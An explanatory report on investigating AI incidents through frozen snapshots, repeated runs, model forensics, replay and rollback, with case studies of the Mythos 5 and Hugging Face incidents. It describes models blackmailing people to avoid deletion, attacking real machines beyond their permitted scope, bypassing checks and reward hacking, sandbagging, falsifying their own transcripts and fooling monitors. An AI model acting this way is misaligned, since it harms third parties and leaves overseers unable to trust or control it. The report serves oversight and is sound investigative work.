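Every run has to start from the same state. In the example system, investigators would switch off the training job, load one worker's context and the memory store from the snapshot, and discard whatever the model wrote during the run. Otherwise, the model in the hundredth test would have notes from the previous 99. The tests therefore cover a single version of the system with its learning switched off. Investigators would need logs and replay to work out how it became that version.

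### What the model did and what it tends to do

The record of an incident shows what a model did once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model in the same position may act differently next time. Dehghantanha and Homayoun cite earlier forensic work that treats this randomness as a fundamental limit on reconstructing an agent's decisions. Repeated runs show how often the model makes the same decision, although they cannot recover the original one.

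What a model did in an incident can differ a great deal from what it usually does when restarted from the same point. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, an internal research model broke into strangers' computers during a cybersecurity test, then stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Anthropic later restarted the model from that point many times and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of these runs. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have carried on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

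Anthropic changed one detail at a time to see what the restraint depended on. The model never backed off when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. When Anthropic inserted a statement into the model's reasoning that the target was real, the model backed off every time. So the model backed off when it believed its target was real, but it seldom reached that belief on its own.

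According to *Propensity Inference* (2026), changes in how often a model behaves a certain way are often more informative than the rate itself. Suppose a model resists shutdown in 10% of runs. It might be protecting its goals, or the test might be so contrived that it could have produced almost any behaviour. The first explanation becomes more likely if the model resists more often when resisting would help it reach its goal, and the rate doesn't change when investigators alter irrelevant details.

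### The method of model forensics

Model forensics means investigating why a model behaved as it did, to tell a mistake from a harmful aim. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay by researchers who work on the method, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that asks a user to approve destructive commands should be enough, but a model that meant to escape oversight would find a way around the filter.

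*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) counts a bad action as misalignment if the system knew the action violated the user's intent and took it anyway, and as a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm. The damage alone does not show whether a system is misaligned because, as the essay points out, an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may cause none.

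*Model Incrimination*, the main paper on the method, generates explanations by reading the model's reasoning and then tests them by changing its environment. In practice, an investigation might run as follows:

1. Read the model's written reasoning from many runs and list every explanation it suggests, including confusion and misread instructions.
2. Work out what each explanation predicts. A model that avoids effort, for instance, should take fewer shortcuts when the proper route is easier.
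3. Alter the prompt or environment so that the explanations predict different results, run the model many times and compare the rates with those from unaltered runs.
4. Repeat this with other kinds of experiment, because nobody has an answer key for a model's motives and several independent findings are the best substitute.

The reasoning is useful as a source of ideas even if it is not an honest account. The third step is the hardest to do well because an edit may change two things at once, or leave traces of the feature it was meant to remove. Removing one cause may also appear to have no effect unless investigators remove another at the same time. The essay advises giving little weight to a failed prediction, since a badly built test is often the more likely explanation.

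It also collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent cause:

- Models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.
- Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results when testers fed it defamatory material about Anthropic. It had taken the material for an attempt to hijack it, which its training had taught it to ignore.
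- DeepSeek R1 did badly on a mathematics test on purpose after reading about the consequences of scoring too well. It often took that document as an instruction to underperform.
- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed a prompt telling it to consider what the situation meant for its goals.

These cases are good reason not to infer intent from an action alone. But they were selected for the essay to make this point, so they don't show how likely the next case is to be innocent. The last one is less reassuring than the others, because 18% is still a high rate of blackmail.

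*Model Incrimination* built six practice environments in which models acting as agents do something worrying, such as taking shortcuts, underperforming on purpose or reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). Reward hacking was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. The essay recommends that such environments offer the model a legitimate way to do the task, make the user's wishes clear and avoid nudging the model towards the bad action. Otherwise, the results may reflect the test more than the model.

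### A model that avoided work

In one of the paper's cases, Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly available Chinese model, had to add an automatic check for a common kind of coding error to a software library, add a small file and save the changes. The library already contained many of these errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model bypassed the check against its instructions instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work, or that its own approach was more proper than the user's.

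The researchers first asked whether the model had misunderstood the task. If it had, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone when asked about the situation as an outsider, but it never did. If it was avoiding work, it should have taken the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as the number of errors fell.

They then looked for signs that the model knew its developer would disapprove. After finishing its work, the model could choose how much of it a reviewer would check, and the narrower review would have hidden the shortcut. If the model was trying to hide its cheating, it should have chosen the narrower review more often after cheating than after honest work, but the researchers never saw this. They concluded that the laziness was real but that they had no substantial evidence of misalignment.

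That conclusion is suitably cautious, because the model might have recognised the test or been confused by the choice of review. The review experiment also applies a stricter standard than the essay's definition of misalignment, which requires only that a system knowingly go against the user's wishes. A model could do that without trying to hide it.

### A model that attacked real computers

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 was trying to retrieve a secret from a fictional company in a cybersecurity exercise. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside machines installed the package. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those machines to enter a real security company's database.

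In July, Anthropic described this and two similar incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It has since withdrawn that interpretation and admits it relied too heavily on what the model said it believed. Its later experiments tested whether Mythos 5 was sincerely mistaken or was interpreting the evidence however it needed to in order to continue.

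Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that conclusion in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the model's bias against that conclusion, because the copies had not read the prompt saying there was no internet access, but it shows that the model could recognise the evidence.

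In a more persuasive experiment, Anthropic returned the model to the moment when it was about to commit to the PyPI plan and strengthened the signs that the system was real. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had been causing the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common.

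Some of what Mythos 5 read did change its behavior. When a line in the latest output explicitly stated that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if the model had taken three turns since. Anthropic suspects that continuing to act made the model more likely to stick to its plan.

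UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had a separate incident with the same model, Mythos 5, in July. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real person's software project and created fake accounts to press that person to accept it.

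Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, re-created that moment from a summary. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary to save space in its context. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. With about four, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone real. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Even when they added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 30%.

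The results of the two investigations seem to conflict on whether plain information stops the model, which may be due to where the information appeared. The line that made the difference in Anthropic's investigation was in the newest output, whereas the British investigation added its information to a summary of past work. The experiment with reminders shows how quickly an instruction can lose its effect.

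Both investigations concluded that the model's reasoning favoured whatever let it finish the task, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond that. This is hard to classify as either a mistake or misalignment, because the distinction depends on what the system knew, and Mythos 5 had argued itself into believing that the environment was simulated. Better information alone would not have made the model safe, so a developer would also need barriers that work whatever the model concludes. The developer could not rely on another AI to read the reasoning and raise the alarm either. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the incident, they accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated.

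### Measurements inside the network

Investigators who have the weights can also study a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. These might reveal something the written reasoning leaves out. Anthropic's assessment includes one of the most detailed audits of this kind on a real incident. The audit used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into a paragraph of explanation, and a "template lens", which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

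Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in connection with 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's explanation indicated that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. The lens found words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences describing a simulation, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both findings are consistent with the model having doubts it did not write down, but the difference in uncertain words is small, and the autoencoder's explanations can be fabricated. Anthropic considers the evidence inconclusive by itself and trusts the model's written reasoning and answers more, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

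Some of the readings also have an innocent interpretation. When the model told a questioner that its actions were harmless, the autoencoder sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing, and did so consistently in 4% of such answers. But the model was writing an argument that it was in a simulation, so the autoencoder may simply have described the text.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) introduces AMS, a scanner that looks for tampering with a model's safety training. Safety training makes a model's activations for harmful content differ from those for harmless content. AMS measures the size of this difference in standard deviations (σ). It can also check whether the direction of the difference has changed, using a similarity score where 1 means no change.

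| What happened to the safety training | Separation | Similarity of direction | Detected by AMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed, or never given | 0.5 to 1.4σ | Not reported | Yes, from the separation |
| Edit to the weights that shrinks the separation and turns its direction | 3.33σ | 0.30 | Yes, from the separation |
| Edit to the weights that only turns the direction | 4.54σ | 0.84 | Yes, from the direction |
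| Further training that changes behaviour but leaves both intact | 5.45σ | Preserved | No |

The middle two rows and the last row each describe one model. The undetected model had the largest separation in the table but complied with 97% of harmful requests.

The paper tested AMS on 14 model configurations, each time setting the thresholds without the model being classified. AMS got ten right, or 71%, but with so small a sample the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The 95% confidence intervals for the separation measurements had a median width of 3.4σ, so many models could have fallen on either side of the threshold. AMS might serve as a quick first check in an emergency investigation. A fail would be a reason to look closer, but a pass would mean little, particularly for a system that had continued training itself.

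### Comparing versions

Investigators who have an earlier checkpoint can look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* subtracts one version's weights from the other's and keeps only the strongest direction in the difference, which can isolate a planted behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a harmless model to imitate the suspect's activations, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ.

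Goodfire, an interpretability company, exaggerates the difference between two versions so that rare behaviour becomes common enough to see. At each word, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The method samples from

logits_after + α (logits_after − logits_before)

where α is a positive number that sets how much to exaggerate. Suppose an update raised the odds of a dangerous reply from one in a billion to one in a million. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss it. With α = 1, the odds rise by the same factor again, to one in a thousand, and a few thousand runs would probably find it.

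The exaggerated model is not the one that was running, so its behaviour can suggest what to investigate but can't establish how often the original model behaved that way. In the example system, legitimate learning would also change the weights every few minutes, and the comparison would exaggerate those changes too. Using checkpoints from just before and after the suspected change would limit how much legitimate learning the comparison picks up.

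### If the system has changed its architecture

Many of these tools could stop working on a system that had redesigned its own network. Investigators cannot subtract one set of weights from another if the layers no longer match. An autoencoder trained on the old network's activations might still produce fluent but meaningless paragraphs about the new one, which would be worse than an obvious failure. The redesigned system might also do more of its reasoning in activations and less in words.

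A frozen system at least does not change while investigators rebuild their tools. Tests of behaviour need only inputs and outputs, so they work on any architecture. Goodfire's formula would also still work after a redesign, provided both versions used the same list of words. The self-modifying systems described so far mostly edit their tools, memories or weights, so ordinary methods may still apply to the first emergencies.

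This answer works better for behaviour than for internal measurements. To check a rebuilt tool, investigators need cases in which they already know what it should find, and a new architecture would have none. They could create some by planting known behaviours in copies of the frozen model, but that would take time. Losing readable reasoning would be harder to make up for. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* concedes that model forensics depends on readable reasoning, because even a perfect tool for answering yes-or-no questions would not show investigators which questions to ask. A board should give almost no weight to a rebuilt tool's all-clear until the tool has found planted behaviours in the new architecture.

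### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simulation awareness is its recognition that its surroundings are artificial, though it may not know what the test is for. The two can bias results in opposite directions. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would outside the test, while one that thinks its actions have no real consequences may behave worse.

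Järviniemi and colleagues measured both in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Each gave a model a permitted target and an opportunity to attack someone else.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
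| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model nearly always stated, correctly, that the results were fake. The investigators left Astra out of their re-creation of the July incident for the same reason. The low rates for Anthropic's newer models are just as hard to interpret because those models were much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment. Their low rates may reflect better behavior or a greater ability to recognize the test.

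A model may recognise more than its written reasoning reveals. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when investigators asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers. Other counts depend heavily on what they include. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a company blog post, found references to the evaluation set-up in about 61% of runs by Kimi K3 and 28% by Claude Sonnet 5. It included any mention of a grader or reference answer, a much looser standard than suspecting an alignment test.

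Recognising a test can also make some models misbehave. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes Gemini models that recognised which bad action a test was designed to detect and deliberately took it. Investigators therefore cannot correct for awareness simply by assuming that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

Testing a snapshot in isolation gives the model many clues that it is being tested, such as imitation services that respond too quickly. Starting from the real transcript helps because most of what the model reads is then genuine. But Anthropic notes that a model restarted in the middle of an attack may misbehave partly because it is continuing what it has already begun. Investigators should run tests both from the transcript and from a fresh start, and report how often the model suspected it was being tested in each case.

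### How much a clean result should reassure

Suppose that investigators think there is a 20% chance that the frozen system has a harmful aim, and that their tests never flag a harmless system. Among 100 such systems, 20 would be harmful. If the tests detect 80% of harmful systems, they flag 16 and miss four, which get a clean result along with the 80 harmless ones. The chance that a system with a clean result is harmful is then 4 in 84, or about 5%. If the tests detect only 40%, they miss 12, and the chance is 12 in 92, or about 13%.

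In general, if p is the chance of a harmful aim before testing and s the share of harmful systems that the tests catch, the chance after a clean result is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

| Chance before testing | After a clean result, if tests catch 80% | After a clean result, if tests catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 20% | 5% | 13% |
| 50% | 17% | 38% |

Evaluation awareness lowers s, the share of harmful systems that the tests catch. Tests that catch 80% of harmful systems when none are aware of being tested might catch 40% when half of them recognise the tests and behave well.

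More tests will help only if they fail for different reasons. If three independent tests would each catch a problem 40% of the time, passing all three lowers a 20% probability of a problem to about 5%. But if the system recognises all three as tests, passing the second and third adds no evidence. Twenty variations on one simulated scenario are less useful than one such scenario, one re-creation from the transcript and one comparison of weights.

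The assumption that the tests never flag a harmless system is generous, given how many alarming cases have had innocent explanations. If the tests flagged 10% of harmless systems, a flagged system would have a 67% chance of having a harmful aim when the tests catch 80% of harmful systems, and a 50% chance when they catch 40%. More forensic work would then be needed before anyone treated a positive result as proof.

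Nobody knows the true value of s for a system that has changed itself. Investigators could estimate it by running their tests on models with planted faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, that it does not admit to when asked. An estimate from such models would probably be too high, because a deliberately trained behaviour can leave unusually clear traces, while a fault that arose over many rounds of self-modification may not leave them. A developer that cites a clean result in its safety case should therefore state what share of planted faults the same tests caught, and how often the frozen model suspected it was being tested.

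## Reconstructing how the system changed

The main objection to relying on a frozen copy is that it records only one moment in the process of self-improvement. Suppose the example system's snapshot shows that its procedure for accepting new tools lacks a security check it once had. The snapshot doesn't show whether the system dropped the check because a badly designed test rewarded speed, or accidentally deleted it while tidying its code. It also doesn't show whether the system would have removed other checks next. Investigators could test the frozen model for months and still not find out either of these things.

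Working out where the system was heading is harder. Responders can copy the system, the updater and the evaluator, but the next change also depends on the environment that supplies the system's experience. They cannot copy that environment, because much of it consists of users, websites and other systems outside the developer's control.

### What a series of snapshots can recover

A developer that keeps many snapshots, the logs between them and the update procedure can recover much of the history. If the example system updates every five minutes, it produces 2,880 versions in ten days. If a fault appeared at one update and stayed, investigators could test the middle version, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Twelve rounds would find the update. If the developer had kept only one version an hour, eight rounds would narrow the change to the 12 updates within a single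 hour.

Investigators could then test a suspected cause, such as a batch of training data. They would load the last good version, repeat the update without that batch, and see whether the fault still appeared. This would show whether the fault depended on the batch, which they couldn't tell from a log alone because it records only that the batch came first.

The method works much less well for gradual change. If a tendency grew slightly at each of 500 updates, no single version would mark its start, and removing any one batch would make almost no difference. Investigators would have to measure the tendency in many versions and look for a trend. They might find that it grew fastest while the system was learning from one kind of task.

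### Why replay diverges

Replay means running a snapshot again with the recorded inputs. A computer given the same starting state and inputs should produce the same outputs, but a language model often doesn't, even when its operators set it to always choose the most probable next token.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the total. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

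Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times, so a replay would have reproduced any given answer less than 8% of the time. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City.

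The researchers then changed the chip's routines to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, an improved version of this method took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. A developer could use this method to make this part of a replay exact, but would have to run the system at the slower speed before any emergency.

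Other differences would remain in the example system. Its 200 workers exchange messages, and a small timing change can alter which message a worker reads first. Investigators can supply recorded tool results only until the model makes a request it did not make originally. They cannot safely send that request to the real service, which may also have changed. Hugging Face, for instance, shut OpenAI's agents out on 13 July. If the system learns from its own outputs, any divergence also affects the next weights.

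Even an inexact replay can help investigators identify which version of the model wrote a transcript. Instead of letting each version write a new answer, they can feed it the recorded text and calculate the probability it assigns to each token. Suppose one version gives the tokens in a 1,000-token passage an average probability of 0.80 (the geometric mean), and another gives them 0.79. The whole passage is then about 290,000 times as probable under the first version. Versions only one update apart might be too similar to distinguish.

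Inexact replay is also good enough for experiments that change one input and compare how often the model misbehaves, because comparing rates doesn't require a word-for-word match. But only the logs can show which of several likely paths the system took.

### The investigations of the Hugging Face attack

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best real test of reconstruction so far. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI investigated with help from the security company CrowdStrike. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an outside investigation by two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

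| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | May to July, plus earlier training | 26 June to 13 July, mostly from 7 July |
| Records | Training and test runs, and its own infrastructure | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from their message board |
| Main model | Locked away after the incident | No access |
| Method | Security investigation and a review of reasoning in millions of runs | Six days on site, interviews with nine researchers, and AI analysis costing about $400,000 |
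| Control over publication | Its own report | OpenAI could remove non-public information |

METR's findings therefore come from records alone, without any experiments on the main model.

The quality of those findings depended on how complete the records were. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and later calculated that they covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit it supplied nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators learned only then that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. To check the larger set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They found it for 93 and probably identified the agent behind six more.

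The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent saw a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Small errors hardly matter in an account of a four-day attack, but in a system that updated every five minutes, a one-minute error would match an action to the wrong version about 20% of the time. The logs of such a system should therefore record the version number with every action.

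METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their cybersecurity test worked. Many had been given impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the correct answer without doing the task, but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. In fact, OpenAI had not set up that check.

An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or records of other agents' attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's account better explains why agents that already had an answer continued. However, the motives overlapped, and METR did not have time to check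 the classifications in detail.

About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent started the main board. Another agent with the same task and a larger computing budget took over its research and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments. Agents divided up work, asked for approval and vetoed one another's plans. Some ran experiments that they expected to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

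METR believes the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. A copy of the research model's weights would contain a tendency to cooperate, but not the message board, the division of labour or the shared discoveries.

METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded studying how the behaviour arose in training, so only OpenAI could do so. OpenAI's records show that on 12 May an agent that needed an unavailable file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant over one of the research model's training runs, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common.

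Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its tools could not set one. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. A snapshot from July could show that the model had learned to look for such workarounds, but the training records were needed to show how the tendency grew. The trend is consistent with OpenAI's explanation that rewards reinforced the behaviour. Repeating the training without those rewards would be a stronger test of that explanation.

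The test also contributed to the behaviour. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. A replay with easy tasks or short time limits might never have produced the behaviour.

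METR could not explain why many agents, including all the main coordinators it had identified, stopped at around 01:30 on 12 July. At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which the record showed one command while the computer ran another or returned a false result. Replaying the recorded commands would therefore not reproduce what those agents did. The cases METR found were obvious, small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the messages, so they could have changed some of them.

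The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The model sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. For a self-modifying system, the developer should at least have a different model check the analysis, and people should read a random sample of the original records.

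### When a system learns in use

Even a perfect reconstruction covers only past changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that current safety tests depend on training ending before use begins. A developer trains a model, fixes its weights, tests it and releases it, so the tested model is the one people use. If the weights keep changing during use, the test results gradually stop applying.

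The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then learns from its users. It could change in several ways without an attacker or a harmful aim. It may learn more about attacking software from legitimate security researchers. Users who object to a refusal often have good reasons, so the assistant may learn to give in whenever someone objects. It may also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously during one.

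Suppose the example system complies with 1% of harmful requests when investigators test it, and each later update multiplies that rate by 1.01. After one day, or 288 updates, the rate would be about 18%. Comparing neighbouring versions would show almost no change at any point, so the developer would have to compare each new version with the one investigators tested.

The essay suggests four safeguards for learning systems:

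- a limit on how far a system may drift from its tested state before new tests are required;
- logs of what it learned;
- a separation between the parts that learn and the parts that carry safety behaviour;
- continuous monitoring by regulators.

It also proposes checking after every batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. That might reveal damage before the system's behaviour changed, but researchers do not yet have mature tools for tracking such mechanisms as a model learns. The system may also learn from frequent testing and get better at passing the tests.

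The essay's argument is theoretical and isn't backed by an experiment of its own. The essay says that continual learning has not arrived at scale in frontier models and may still be some way off. But the reasoning applies directly to the emergency response, which deals with systems that change while they work. A clean result from a frozen version supports running that version with learning switched off, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen once updates resume.

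### Restarting the system to observe it

Investigators could restart the process in isolation and watch it change. This is the only direct way to see how the updater, the evaluator and the system affect one another, and it allows experiments that are impossible with logs alone. If the same harmful edit appeared in most restarts, the cause would probably be the update procedure or the starting state. If it appeared rarely, the cause would more likely be chance or something in the original environment.

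Investigators would need many restarts to find rare changes. If a harmful edit had a 10% chance of appearing in each restart, they would miss it 35% of the time with ten restarts and would need 29 for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the imitation environment lacked whatever caused the edit, no number of restarts would be enough.

Restarting the system to observe it would be dangerous because it would also restart the process that caused the emergency. The system might become more capable than the version staff had designed the isolation for, and might then get past new safeguards as quickly as OpenAI's agents did in July. Each restart would also create successors, which staff would have to secure as carefully as the original snapshot.

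A trial update would carry less risk than running the whole loop. Investigators could let the update procedure calculate the next change without applying it, then inspect the change and test the resulting version with learning switched off. If that did not answer their question, they could allow a fixed number of updates with no outside connection and the evaluator locked. There would be a case for running the whole loop only if both methods failed.

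A restart partly reverses the halt, so neither the people who want to study the system nor the team that wants it back in service should authorise one. The board that decides whether a halted system resumes should also decide on restarts for research. It could approve a written plan that sets the number of updates, the tools available and the results that would end the experiment. Any observer should be able to stop the experiment without asking permission. After the July attack, OpenAI likewise made the return of affected models depend on the work involved, with restrictions on networks and prompts, monitoring and review.

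### Access for outside investigators

A developer has an interest in the outcome of its own investigation, so outsiders need enough access to check it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. The last column below adds what an incident investigator could do at each level.

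| Level | Access to the model | Information | What an incident investigator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read outputs | Minimal | Whether the frozen model repeats the behaviour |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as activations or token probabilities | Substantial | Also whether this version probably wrote a transcript |
| AL3 | Full access, including the ability to train it further | Comprehensive | Also how the model responds to a repeated or altered update |

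METR's investigation fits none of these levels, because METR had extensive records but no access to the main model. It could reconstruct what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but it could not change a detail and see whether they would still attack. AL1 access would have allowed that experiment, but it comes with too little information to show how 1,200 agents worked together. An agreement for investigating incidents should therefore specify access to records and access to the model separately. For a self-modifying system, it should also cover earlier versions and the update procedure, since even AL3 access to a single snapshot would not show how the system reached that state.

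Deeper access carries risks. Charnock and colleagues note that token probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and that full access increases the chance of theft. They suggest giving investigators controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and secure rooms on the developer's premises instead of copies of the weights. They also recommend continued access to the same version so that others can repeat the tests. A sealed snapshot makes this possible.

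Investigators also need enough time. METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas it had six days at OpenAI.

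Good access is of limited use if the developer controls what investigators can publish. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR says that, apart from omissions it notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its judgement during drafting and editing, though it stands by its findings.

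OpenAI's own account gives readers even less to check. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the incident, criticizes the company's report for quoting essentially none of the models' reasoning. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wanted outsiders to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents. The commenter suggested that the law should require this for sufficiently severe incidents if companies would not agree to it.

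A legal requirement would remove METR's worry about losing future invitations, but investigators would still depend on the developer to find and hand over the evidence. A developer could reduce that dependence by sending an outside body encrypted copies of the logs as the system writes them. The body would get the key when an alarm sounded, and could then compare its copy with whatever the developer supplied.

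## Rolling back to an earlier version

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved version. It lets a developer remove a fault without understanding it, but it works only if the earlier version was sound and the developer restores every part of the system that the fault affected.

Suppose a worker in the example system writes a note in the memory store saying that a permission check is slow and unnecessary. Other workers read the note, edit their tools to skip the check and give themselves wider access to files. The training job trains on their work, so the new weights make the model more likely to skip the check too. Finally, the system removes the test in its update procedure that would have rejected such changes.

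| If responders restore only | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Weights | Workers read the note and use the edited tools, and the training job relearns the habit |
| Memory | The edited tools still skip the check, and the weights still favour skipping it |
| Tools | Workers follow the note and make the same edit again |
| Permissions | The system loses its extra access but keeps the habit of granting it |
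| Update procedure | New changes face the missing test, but the changes already accepted stay in use |

Restoring all five would remove the fault, but similar experience could bring it back, because the earlier update procedure included the test but let the system delete it. The developer therefore has to correct the procedure before switching updates back on. Rollback also doesn't affect outputs and successors that have already left the system.

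Responders should treat permissions differently from the other parts, giving the restored system only the access that both the old and the current records allow. An old snapshot may include permissions that people have since withdrawn, so restoring it exactly could undo part of the isolation.

An agent's memory is easy to overlook in a rollback because it looks like data rather than part of the system. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that errors accumulate and persist when agents rewrite their own memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists, among other attacks, one that lies dormant in an agent's memory and one that plants a lasting backdoor in its skills. Restoring an earlier model alone would remove neither. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's context and working environment together, but keeps information from the failed attempt so that the agent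 can do better next time. This is sensible after an ordinary mistake, but after an emergency it would carry material from the suspect period into the restored system.

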